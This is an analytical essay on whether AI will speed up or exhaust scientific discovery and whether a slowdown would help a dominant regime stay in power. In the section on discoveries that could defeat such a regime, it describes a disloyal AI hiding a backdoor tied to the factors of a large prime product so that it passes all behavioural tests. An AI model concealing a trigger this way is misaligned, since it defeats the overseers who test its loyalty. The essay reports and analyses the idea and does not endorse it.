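In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 AI systems had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. Older chat models tended to suggest similar ideas. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, suggested more varied ones, so the lack of variety may be temporary.

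Every system proposed null hypotheses, such as that a drug has no effect, less often than the scientists did. Null results are useful because they save other people from pursuing dead ends. Bao and colleagues found that among 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences, the share without any null finding had been falling for years but rose after ChatGPT appeared. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI contributed. The scientists were also cautious when deciding which AI ideas to adopt, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than about whether it was new.

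Two other studies reach opposite conclusions about the value of research with AI. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) scores AI-generated ideas 21% lower for potential impact than later human papers on the same subjects. The difference is clear in all of the twelve fields except mathematics. The score is based on the citations of similar papers, and it is a poor guide to any single idea because, for human papers, its correlation with the citations they actually received is only 0.155.

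*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared more than a million published papers from 2004 to 2024. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Scientists who applied existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in new ways, while those who adapted AI to their own field more often introduced new concepts. The two studies are compatible because people chose the research questions in the published papers, while AI chose them in the other study. The AI used in the published papers was also mostly much older than today's agents.

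Bao and colleagues also tested whether AI can judge research ideas. They gave three models the same rating instructions as the scientists, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure. The models gave most ideas similar, fairly good scores. This weakness may be fixable, because all three models are much older than today's best, and a small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did clearly better.

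Judgement of this kind matters less when AI works on a famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians have already stated the problem exactly and agreed that it is important, and a computer can check a formal proof. In much other research, somebody has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, so the gains in mathematics may be a poor guide to other fields until AI gets better at this.

### Counting computers as well as people

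Castellacci and colleagues pointed out in July 2026 that papers per researcher and speed at writing and coding had risen sharply, but that novelty and the number of breakthroughs had not risen to match. They concluded that AI's benefits to individual scientists were well established, but that nobody had shown a faster pace of discovery for science as a whole. Mathematical results since then have made that conclusion out of date for at least one field.

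Nearly every field lacks a measure of research productivity that counts computing power as an input. Cunningham and colleagues attempted one for AI algorithms, but had to guess how companies divide their spending. Without such a measure, AI can appear to raise research productivity when it has lowered it. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year on 100 researchers, who make ten discoveries a year. It then spends another $10 million a year on computing, and they make fifteen. Discoveries per person have risen by half, even though discoveries per dollar have fallen by a quarter.

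Bloom and colleagues' method could handle this because it starts from spending rather than the number of people, but someone would first have to obtain the spending figures. Constantin writes that an independent group of mathematicians that advises on AI has asked companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published prompts for only ten of its October proofs.

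Economists would also have to decide whether to measure computing in dollars or in calculations. If a typical discovery needs ten times as many calculations as it did a few years ago, but each calculation costs a tenth as much, research productivity is unchanged per dollar but has fallen tenfold per calculation. The dollar measure shows whether society can afford to keep up the pace, while the calculation measure is a better guide to whether discoveries are getting harder, and so to what would happen once computers stopped getting cheaper.

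## Is there an end to what can be discovered, and would AI reach it sooner?

Computers can't keep getting cheaper forever, because physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy can provide. It is less clear whether discovery also has a limit. Discovery might never slow down. It might keep slowing without ever stopping, as in the example of the constant research staff. Or it might end because researchers have found everything important.

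Discovery could continue without slowing only if research effort grew as fast as the difficulty of research and there were no limit to what technology can do. If effort levelled off but there was always something better to find, discovery would slow without stopping. It would end only if there were a limit and researchers kept working long enough to reach it.

Whether discovery has ended or only slowed is partly a matter of degree. In the search model, if the pool has a ceiling, each new record closes half of the remaining gap on average, so researchers never quite reach it. But once an engine is 99.9% as good as physics allows, hardly anyone would notice a further improvement.

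### Technological maturity

The usual argument that discovery will end is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture", from *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, an end point known as technological maturity.

According to the conjecture, the order of research affects when people gain a capability but not whether they do. A neglected technology still becomes easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. A technology that requires a thousand difficult but feasible steps only takes longer.

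Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology could be physically possible but so hard to develop that no amount of research would achieve it. An example might be a hugely complex machine that fails if any part is wrong and that engineers can't test piece by piece. Or researchers might never develop a technology they could have developed. Another difficulty for the conjecture is Jones's Empty Planet, in which technology may stop advancing far below any physical limit.

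The conjecture also gives no timescale. With a β of 3 and initial growth of 1% a year, a constant research staff would need about 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to reach 1,000 times today's level of technology. So the conjecture could be true and still make no difference to a regime that lasted a million years.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists maturity as one of four conditions that together might stabilise the world's values without anyone planning it.

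### What physics rules out

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky gives another version of Hanson's calculation about growth and atoms. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, after 8,200 years each atom in our galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's.

Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, responds to readers who objected that people could keep making life better without using more material. The objection is reasonable for modest growth, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one, but it is hard to believe for growth on this scale.

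The physicist Thomas Murphy makes a similar calculation for energy in *Limits to economic growth*. He starts from today's use of 18 trillion watts and assumes it grows 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. In just over 400 years, people would be using more power than reaches Earth as sunlight, and in about 1,300, more than the Sun's whole output. Waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source.

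Some technologies are already close to their limits. Electric motors are 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps can improve only about threefold before they reach the theoretical maximum for white light.

For computing, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the ceiling as follows.

1. Erasing a bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit. This means that one joule of energy can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.
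2. A simple calculation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses 8 bits. Allowing for intermediate steps, Forethought rounds this up to 10.
3. Chips can therefore do at most about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule.
4. Today's chips do about 10^13, so they can become about three million times as efficient.

If efficiency doubled every two years, as chip density has, chips would reach this ceiling in about 43 years. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

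These limits rule out constant percentage growth for ever, but discovery could still continue at a slowing pace. With a β of 3 and a constant number of researchers, technology would become only about six times as advanced over Karnofsky's 8,200 years, so the number of atoms in the galaxy would not limit it. Murphy also says that innovation could continue after economic growth ends.

### Announcements that science is nearly finished

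Other writers have argued that science is running out of things to discover. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress limits itself. Some sciences, such as geography, have a bounded subject that people can finish exploring. Others become too expensive or too hard to understand. Stent also expected prosperity to weaken people's drive to achieve more.

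The journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that scientists had already made the greatest discoveries, such as evolution, quantum mechanics and the structure of DNA. In his view, they could now only fill in details or speculate about things nobody could test. In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of nature's forces by 2020, and he won the bet.

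The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached a milder conclusion in *Scientific Progress* (1978). Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* quotes his explanation that returns diminish because our "knowledge-yielding interactions with nature" cost more and more. Rescher proposed that the number of first-rate findings grows with the logarithm of total effort, as the number of records does in the search model. He therefore expected science to keep slowing without ever ending.

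Predictions that discovery will end have a poor record. In 1781 the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange compared mathematics to a mine that was already almost too deep, and thought mathematicians would have to abandon it unless they found new veins. Mathematicians went on to find many. Stent thought the most exciting period of molecular genetics was over, but within a few years biologists had learned to cut and join DNA, which made the biotechnology industry possible. In 1980 Stephen Hawking suggested that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century, but he later stopped believing that they would ever find one.

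The failure of past predictions that discovery would end is a reason to distrust anyone who announces a date, but it doesn't show that discovery has no end. People remember the failed predictions because they are funny, and some fields have ended, such as the search for new continents. Horgan's view is harder to refute than the others because it concerns only the deepest discoveries in pure science. Even if he is right, engineers could go on inventing for centuries after physicists had found the last law of nature.

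The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that discovery has no natural limit. He holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid if they have the right knowledge, and that every good explanation reveals new problems to solve. This is a good reason not to assume that people will run out of questions. But it doesn't address how long each answer will take, so discovery could still become extremely slow. People might also keep finding new explanations long after they have built the best possible engine.

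### New combinations of old ideas

Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. If inventions combine earlier ones, each new invention adds to what later inventors can combine, so they are unlikely to run out of things to try.

Suppose a recipe can include or leave out each ingredient. Two ingredients allow four recipes: neither, the first alone, the second alone, or both. Each extra ingredient doubles the number, so N ingredients allow 2^N recipes. The table shows how long a laboratory would take to test them all at 1,000 a day.

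| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 day |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2.9 years |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 2,900 years |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 3 million years |

A laboratory a thousand times as large could handle only ten more ingredients in the same time. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to produce ideas than by our ability to process a huge number of them into usable form. The scientists in Google's survey whose backlogs of untested hypotheses had grown face a small version of this problem.

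Most combinations are useless. According to Jones, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked at a seminar whether most were like chicken ice cream. But Jones shows that recombination can sustain exponential growth even if good recipes are very rare. This happens with the exponential pool from the search model, where each further step up makes a result rarer by the same factor.

1. Each time researchers double the number of recipes they have tried, the best one improves by the same amount, about 0.7 times the value of an average recipe.
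2. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so it also adds about 0.7.
3. With 10 ingredients, the best recipe is about 7.5 times as good as the average. With 20 it is 14.4 times as good, and with 40 it is 28.3 times as good. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore roughly doubles the best result.
4. If researchers increase the number of ingredients by 2% a year, technology also improves by about 2% a year.

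How fast technology grows depends on how common good recipes are. If the quality of recipes follows a normal distribution, technology grows half as fast as the number of ingredients. If good recipes are rarer than that, technology may advance only in equal steps, even if the number of ingredients grows exponentially. If good recipes are somewhat more common than in a normal distribution, growth accelerates.

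In Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows exponentially because the number of researchers does. If a constant staff added the same number of ingredients every year, the exponential pool would yield improvements of equal size, so percentage growth would still decline. But it would decline much more slowly than in the ordinary search model, where a constant staff produces smaller and smaller improvements.

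Recombination also can't raise an upper limit on what can be discovered. If the value of each recipe is drawn uniformly from a range with a fixed maximum, ten ingredients give enough combinations to reach about 99.9% of that maximum, so more combinations would bring the end of discovery sooner.

The weakest part of the model is that researchers have to judge every recipe. Adding a thirty-first ingredient creates more than a billion new recipes. Jones suggests that experts can dismiss most bad ideas at once, as chess grandmasters dismiss bad moves. An expert can reject chicken ice cream without making it, but researchers may discover that a promising drug is toxic only when they run a trial. AI could help a great deal if it learned to recognise bad combinations without testing them.

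Patents suggest that recombination matters. Jones cites evidence that the share of American patents combining existing technologies in a new way rose from about half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades. But the economist Songyuan Teng asks whether recombination sustains progress or slows it by crowding out fundamentally new ideas.

### How much further could AI improve?

Forethought estimates how much "effective compute" could grow before reaching physical limits. Effective compute counts better software as extra computing power, so software that gets the same result with half the calculations doubles effective compute.

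| Source of growth | Possible increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About a trillionfold | AI training could become far more efficient than human learning |
| Better chips | About a millionfold or more | Landauer's limit |
| More chips, using solar power on Earth | About 100,000-fold | AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and energy supply 3,000-fold |
| More chips, using all the Sun's output | About 100-trillion-fold | Solar power in space could add another factor of a billion |

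Together these allow an increase of about 10^23 times with energy captured on Earth, or 10^32 times with all the Sun's energy. Forethought calls this a rough research note. The software estimate, which ranges from a billionfold to a thousand-trillion-fold, is the least certain because it relies on an assumed amount of computing for training GPT-6 and a guess at how far AI could surpass the brain.

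If effective compute kept growing exponentially, it would soon reach even limits this high. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that it grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach the Earth-based limit in 23 years and the limit for all the Sun's energy in 32. A billion times as much energy would add only nine years.

Practical limits would probably slow growth before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the largest training runs to grow only about another 10,000-fold before they run short of power or hit other limits, probably within a decade.

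These limits apply to AI itself, not to everything it might discover. If each new capability took ten times as much computing as the last, a 10^23-fold increase would bring only 23 new capabilities.

### A burst followed by a plateau

An explosion of discovery could bring a permanent slowdown sooner, though people sometimes treat the two as rival predictions. If a mine contains a fixed amount of ore, hiring more miners empties it sooner. Similarly, in Karnofsky's calculation, the economy would reach the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy in about 8,200 years if it grew by 2% a year, but in about 250 years if it doubled every year and in about 20 if it doubled every month.

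Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill write in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) that accelerating growth is always only one part of an S-shaped curve, because r eventually falls below 1. They think there is about a 50% chance that AI working on its own software would produce such acceleration, and about a 90% chance if AI and robots could also design and build chips.

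MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. Scientists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and the first people would walk on the Moon in 1929.

By one estimate, a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise about 600-fold, after accounting for discovery getting harder and researchers duplicating one another's work. Allowing for slow experiments and limited equipment raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. In the same analysis's conservative scenario, AI research effort rises about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

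Suppose that β is 3 in Jones's equation, technology starts by growing 1% a year, and total research effort multiplies by five every year for ten years, rising nearly ten-million-fold. Technology becomes about 57 times as advanced, which would take about 400 years at a steady 1% a year. If effort then stops growing, perhaps because nobody can build more computers, technology doubles again in about four years, but the next three doublings take 35 years, 280 years and more than 2,200 years.

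This slowdown happens even if discovery has no end. If there is an end, the burst brings it closer. The next table compares this scenario with constant effort, ignoring duplicated work and the time experiments take.

| Highest possible level of technology | Reached with today's effort | Reached after the AI burst begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 33,000 years | 7 years |
| 100 times today's | 33 million years | 13 years |
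| 1,000 times today's | 33 billion years | 3,400 years |
| 10,000 times today's | 33 trillion years | 3.4 million years |

People now alive could see the end of discovery if the ceiling is 100 times today's level, but if it is 10,000 times, discovery will still be going on, very slowly, after more than three million years. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, or even whether a single number can describe the ceiling. The estimates of physical limits don't settle this, because they concern energy and computing, and nobody has a similar figure for medicine or weapons.

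Genewein and colleagues say it is unknown when obstacles will start to slow automated AI research. They also warn that an AI far more intelligent than people would not be omnipotent and might be unable to cure ageing or build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that almost nobody has estimated how hard particular future technologies would be to develop. It suggests choosing one, such as a probe that copies itself in other star systems, and estimating how long a given number of AI researchers would take to build it. Such estimates can work, as when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. But they can only show that something is possible, not that nothing else remains to be discovered.

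### Which technologies would still take time?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology most, because researchers there can make progress by reasoning or simulation. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Some experiments also have to be done in sequence, so they can't be sped up by running them in parallel.

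"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that slow experiments in some fields would not prevent a century of progress in a decade. Progress depends on the average across fields, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. AI researchers could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and plan the rest extremely well.

This is a good defence of rapid progress, but it doesn't apply to technological maturity. Maturity requires all the important technologies, so when it arrives depends on how long the slowest field takes. If doctors want to know whether a treatment adds thirty years to people's lives, they may have to wait decades, however many AI researchers designed it. The nearest star to the Sun is just over four light years away, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than forty years to get there, and its first report would take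 another four years to reach us.

Construction could cause delays too. AI could design a particle accelerator or a chip factory quickly, but somebody would still have to build it. *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI to start by directing human workers, who could produce much more than they do now. There is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so further growth would depend on robots. Once robots could build more robots, construction could speed up greatly, but people would have to help build the first ones.

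Discovery might therefore stop and start. Mathematicians could run short of important open problems while biologists were still waiting for trial results, and one of those results could open a new field decades after progress had seemed to stop. A government could easily mistake such a pause for the end of discovery.

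## Would slower discovery keep a regime in power?

A lull in discovery protects a government only if discoveries are part of what threatens it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add Japan to the examples of farming and the printing press. They write that the country had almost completely suppressed the use of guns but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

### Farming, printing and guns

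Farming is a hard case for the brake argument. It displaced more equal societies even though it spread over thousands of years, when technology changed far more slowly than it does now.

Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Printers may have settled in cities that would have become Protestant anyway, so Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where the printing press was invented, to isolate the effect of the press. This works only if distance from Mainz affected religion through printing alone. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, agree that print was crucial in Germany in Luther's early years, but warn against assuming that the same was true elsewhere. A change of religion didn't always mean a change of ruler, since several German princes became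 Protestant and kept their thrones.

The Japanese example is wrong as it stands. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that most English-language accounts draw on a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's claims. Under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603, villagers kept large numbers of guns for hunting and for protecting crops from animals. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class 200. After an uprising in 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but the next lord gave them back.

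Enomoto attributes the long peace partly to harsh punishment of private violence and partly to an informal agreement between lords and villagers not to shoot at each other. So the regime kept order for two centuries among people who already had guns.

Japanese gun design did stagnate under the shogunate, which controlled gunsmiths tightly and had few wars to fight. Flintlocks had reached Japan by 1643, but they remained gifts and curiosities. The stagnation may have helped the regime, although much of it was probably a result of peace rather than a cause. Foreign gunmakers kept improving their weapons, and the shogunate fell within fifteen years of the arrival of Perry's fleet. A slowdown in one country is of little use to its government if the rest of the world keeps inventing.

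Technology is also only one of the things that bring governments down, and a regime would face bigger threats from rivals and rebels than from the pace of invention. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, war, resistance and failed succession plans have typically ended totalitarian states. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), which argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, so old age can't be the main reason dictators lose power.

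### Would a dominant regime need the brake?

Technological maturity would end such shocks, but it may be millions of years away or never come. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue, in three steps, that a sufficiently dominant regime could withstand new inventions even before then.

1. Coups usually need soldiers or police to join in or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did this work, and also ran the power stations and factories, nobody could bring the regime down by changing sides or going on strike.
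2. The regime could build far more AI systems than there are people, enough to watch anyone who might become a threat.
3. A new technology can decide a contest between groups of similar strength. If one group already holds nearly all the power, the technology would have to give its opponents an enormous advantage.

The second step depends on the price of computing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times the output of the world economy.

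They add that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. One such decade would cut the cost of watching everyone to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion. So if progress in computing slowed too early, this surveillance could remain unaffordable. They doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone, because it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space.

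If this argument is right, a dominant regime doesn't need discovery to slow down. It could let research continue and be the first to use the results.

A regime that shares the world with others has more to gain from a slowdown. MacAskill considers a future in which no power dominates but defence is so much easier than attack that each keeps what it has. Castles and trenches both gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found new weapons, and a single invention could likewise end the balance in such a world.

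### Discoveries that could still defeat it

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least certain about computer security. If one institution runs the world, a single successful hack might do damage everywhere, which it could not do if power were spread among many institutions with different systems.

They also describe a way for an AI system to hide its disloyalty. Multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is so hard that the regime's testers couldn't do it. A disloyal AI could behave well until somebody showed it the factors of one such product. It would pass every behavioural test until a mathematician found a fast way to factor large numbers, a discovery that might add almost nothing to TFP. The regime could guard against this by examining the AI's internal workings, or by supervising it closely whenever it received an input the testers could not have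 produced.

An AI more capable than the regime's own systems would be another danger, because those systems might watch everything it did without understanding what it was planning. The regime would have to stay at the front of AI research or ban any AI better than its own. Slower discovery would make either policy easier.

Weapons would be less of a threat to the regime, because an attacker would have to destroy every stored copy of its AI systems. But people who escaped into space could build up a rival power beyond its reach. According to MacAskill, sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star in our galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in minutes or hours, so it could become possible soon after an explosion of AI progress.

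A discovery could also change a regime without defeating it. Suppose its founders told it to stay in power, obey the population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new way of communicating then led most people to want a different government, the regime would have to abandon one of the three instructions.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that immortal rulers would keep the same values, because the values of firms, cities and nations often change even when these outlive their members, and software rots even though it never dies. This is a good objection to the idea that immortality is enough to keep values fixed, but it also gives the regime a reason to want slower discovery. Software often fails because the machines and programs around it have changed, and they would change less in a world with few inventions.

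Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that whenever something new came up, the regime could start fresh copies of its original AI, explain the situation and let them decide. The fewer new things the regime had to explain, the lower the risk that the explanation itself would change the copies' values.

### A simple survival model

The numbers in this model are invented to show how the argument works. Suppose each doubling of technology has a 5% chance of ending the regime, and nothing else can end it. The regime then has a 95% chance of surviving one doubling, about a 90% chance of surviving two (0.95 × 0.95), and a 0.95^D chance of surviving D doublings.

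The table applies this to several paths for technology. All but the first and last rows use Jones's equation with a β of 3 and initial growth of 1% a year. In the fourth row, research effort multiplies by five every year for ten years and then stays constant.

| Path of technology | Doublings in a million years | Survival to 10 years | To 1,000 years | To a million years | To a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
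| Steady growth of 1% a year | 14,400 | 99% | 48% | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| Constant effort | 5.0 | 99% | 92% | 78% | 65% |
| A thousand times the effort, then constant | 8.3 | 87% | 78% | 65% | 55% |
| Ten-year AI surge, then constant effort | 12.7 | 74% | 62% | 52% | 44% |
| Fifty doublings in ten years, then none | 50 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The regime's chance of survival drops to one half after about 940 years with steady growth, and after about 53 trillion years with constant effort. Even with constant effort, the chance never stops falling, because discoveries continue slowly. After the first thousand years, each thousandfold increase in time reduces it by about 16%.

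Survival levels off only if technology stops improving or approaches a ceiling. In the last row, it levels off at a very low figure because the regime has to get through fifty doublings first. If the ceiling were only 100 times today's level, the regime would face 6.6 doublings and survival would settle at about 71%. So whether an end to discovery is better for the regime than a long slowdown depends on how many discoveries come before the end.

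The results depend heavily on the 5% figure. At 1% per doubling, the regime has a 95% chance of lasting a million years with constant effort and a 61% chance of surviving the fifty doublings. At 20%, those chances fall to 33% and about 1 in 70,000. With steady growth, the chance of lasting a million years is practically zero at either rate. So if every doubling carries some fixed risk, a regime almost certainly can't last that long without a slowdown, but we can't tell from the model whether it would last that long with one.

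### Does the number of discoveries matter, or their speed?

A real regime would not face the same risk at every doubling, because one doubling might bring better motors and lamps while the next might bring a weapon that a few people could use to kill millions.

The model also leaves out speed, although a government with two centuries to adjust to a technology is presumably safer than one with three months. Suppose instead that a doubling is harmless if it takes at least fifty years, and still carries a 5% risk if it is faster. With constant effort, the first doubling takes 233 years, so the regime is never in danger. With a thousand times the effort, the first three doublings are over within 17 years and the fourth takes 120. The regime has an 86% chance of surviving the first three, and after that it is safe, even though discovery never ends.

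The history of farming counts against the most favourable version of the brake argument. In that version, discoveries are dangerous because they come quickly, so a slowdown would protect a regime just as well as an end to discovery.

Falling research productivity slows invention but doesn't stop knowledge from spreading, so old inventions can also become more dangerous without any new discovery. Luther's protest of 1517 came more than sixty years after Gutenberg's first printing. Suppose only one group knows how to make a terrible weapon, and each year it has a one-in-a-million chance of using it. If the instructions leak to a thousand similar groups, the yearly risk rises to about one in a thousand.

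Threats other than new technology would continue. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation in a century. A regime that faced this risk for a million years would have a 37% chance of surviving, lower than the 78% chance the model gives of surviving technological change with constant effort.

They expect an AI civilisation to be much tougher than ours. Biological diseases wouldn't affect it. The main global threat from large asteroids and volcanic eruptions is dust that blocks sunlight for years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until it settled. But the regime would need to have this technology before discovery slowed down.

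### Rivals catch up when discovery slows

A slowdown could weaken the dominance that is supposed to make a regime safe. Suppose a regime's technology is twice as advanced as a rival's, and both have the same number of researchers, which stays constant. If both sides' technology improved by the same percentage every year, the regime's would stay twice as advanced forever.

But if β is 3, the regime's researchers have harder discoveries left to make than the rival's. If the rival's technology initially grows by 1% a year, the regime will be only 7% ahead after a thousand years, even if the rival never copies anything. To stay twice as advanced, the regime would need eight times as many researchers as the rival.

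A regime that relied on better technology would therefore have to keep its rivals' research small or stop it. One that relied on having many more machines and soldiers would have less to fear, because it could still win by numbers if both sides had similar technology.

A regime can instead become easier to displace while AI progress is speeding up. MacAskill expects that even a small lead could then turn into a decisive advantage, because whoever is ahead also improves faster. The period before the slowdown might therefore be the best time to become dominant, and the time when an existing regime is most at risk of losing power.

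### Surviving the burst first

AI may bring a burst of discovery before any slowdown. In the survival model, technology doubles 5.8 times during the ten-year burst, and the regime has about a 26% chance of falling in that decade. Over the rest of the million years, its chance of survival drops by only another 22 percentage points. If discoveries are more dangerous when they come faster, an even larger share of the total risk comes in the first decade.

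MacAskill thinks the upheaval would give rulers strong reasons to tighten their control. They might face biological weapons that many people could make, or highly persuasive new ideologies, and mass surveillance could help contain both. If new medicine also let them live indefinitely, they would have much more to gain from staying in power. But they might not succeed. *Stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself, and considers this less likely than some other dangers because it requires several unlikely steps.

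MacAskill argues that a regime could secure its future in stages. It might make itself safe for ten years, use that time to make itself safe for another twenty, and then for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The regime's chance of surviving depends on how fast its risk of defeat falls from one period to the next. If each period lasted twice as long as the one before but still carried a 10% chance of defeat, the regime would need 17 periods to reach a million years, and would have only about a 17% chance of getting there. If the chance of defeat also halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. Each period therefore has to be safer than the last as well as longer, and a slowdown in discovery could help make it safer.

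A regime can also avoid the burst by taking power after it. Several governments might fall during the burst, and the last one to take over might then benefit from the slowdown. In that case the slowdown would make a regime more likely to last, but not the one that was in power when the burst began.

### Banning research is different from running out of discoveries

A regime that didn't want to wait for discovery to slow could ban research. But a regime able to stop research everywhere has already defeated most of its rivals, so it needs a ban less. If it rules only part of the world, a ban leaves it vulnerable to foreign powers whose technology keeps improving, as the Tokugawa shogunate was.

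Hanson warns in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself lock in the world's values. A body set up to restrain dangerous research worldwide would need similar strength, so people who feared a permanent regime might create one by trying to control technology.

A ban also leaves the easy discoveries for others to make. Suppose the regime stops all research at today's level of technology, and a secret laboratory then runs AI systems that do a thousand times as much research as the whole world does today. With a β of 3, the laboratory would double its level of technology in 85 days.

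If technology had already doubled five times, as it would in about a million years of constant effort, the same laboratory would need about 7,600 years for the next doubling. The easier discoveries would be gone for rebels and the regime alike. A natural slowdown therefore needs far less policing than a ban, at least against rebels who hope to win by inventing something new.

This suggests a third policy. A regime could keep research going under close guard, use up the easier discoveries itself, and impose a ban only when a secret laboratory could no longer make much progress. The ban would then be much easier to enforce. But the regime would first have to survive those discoveries, and trust the people or AI systems that made them.
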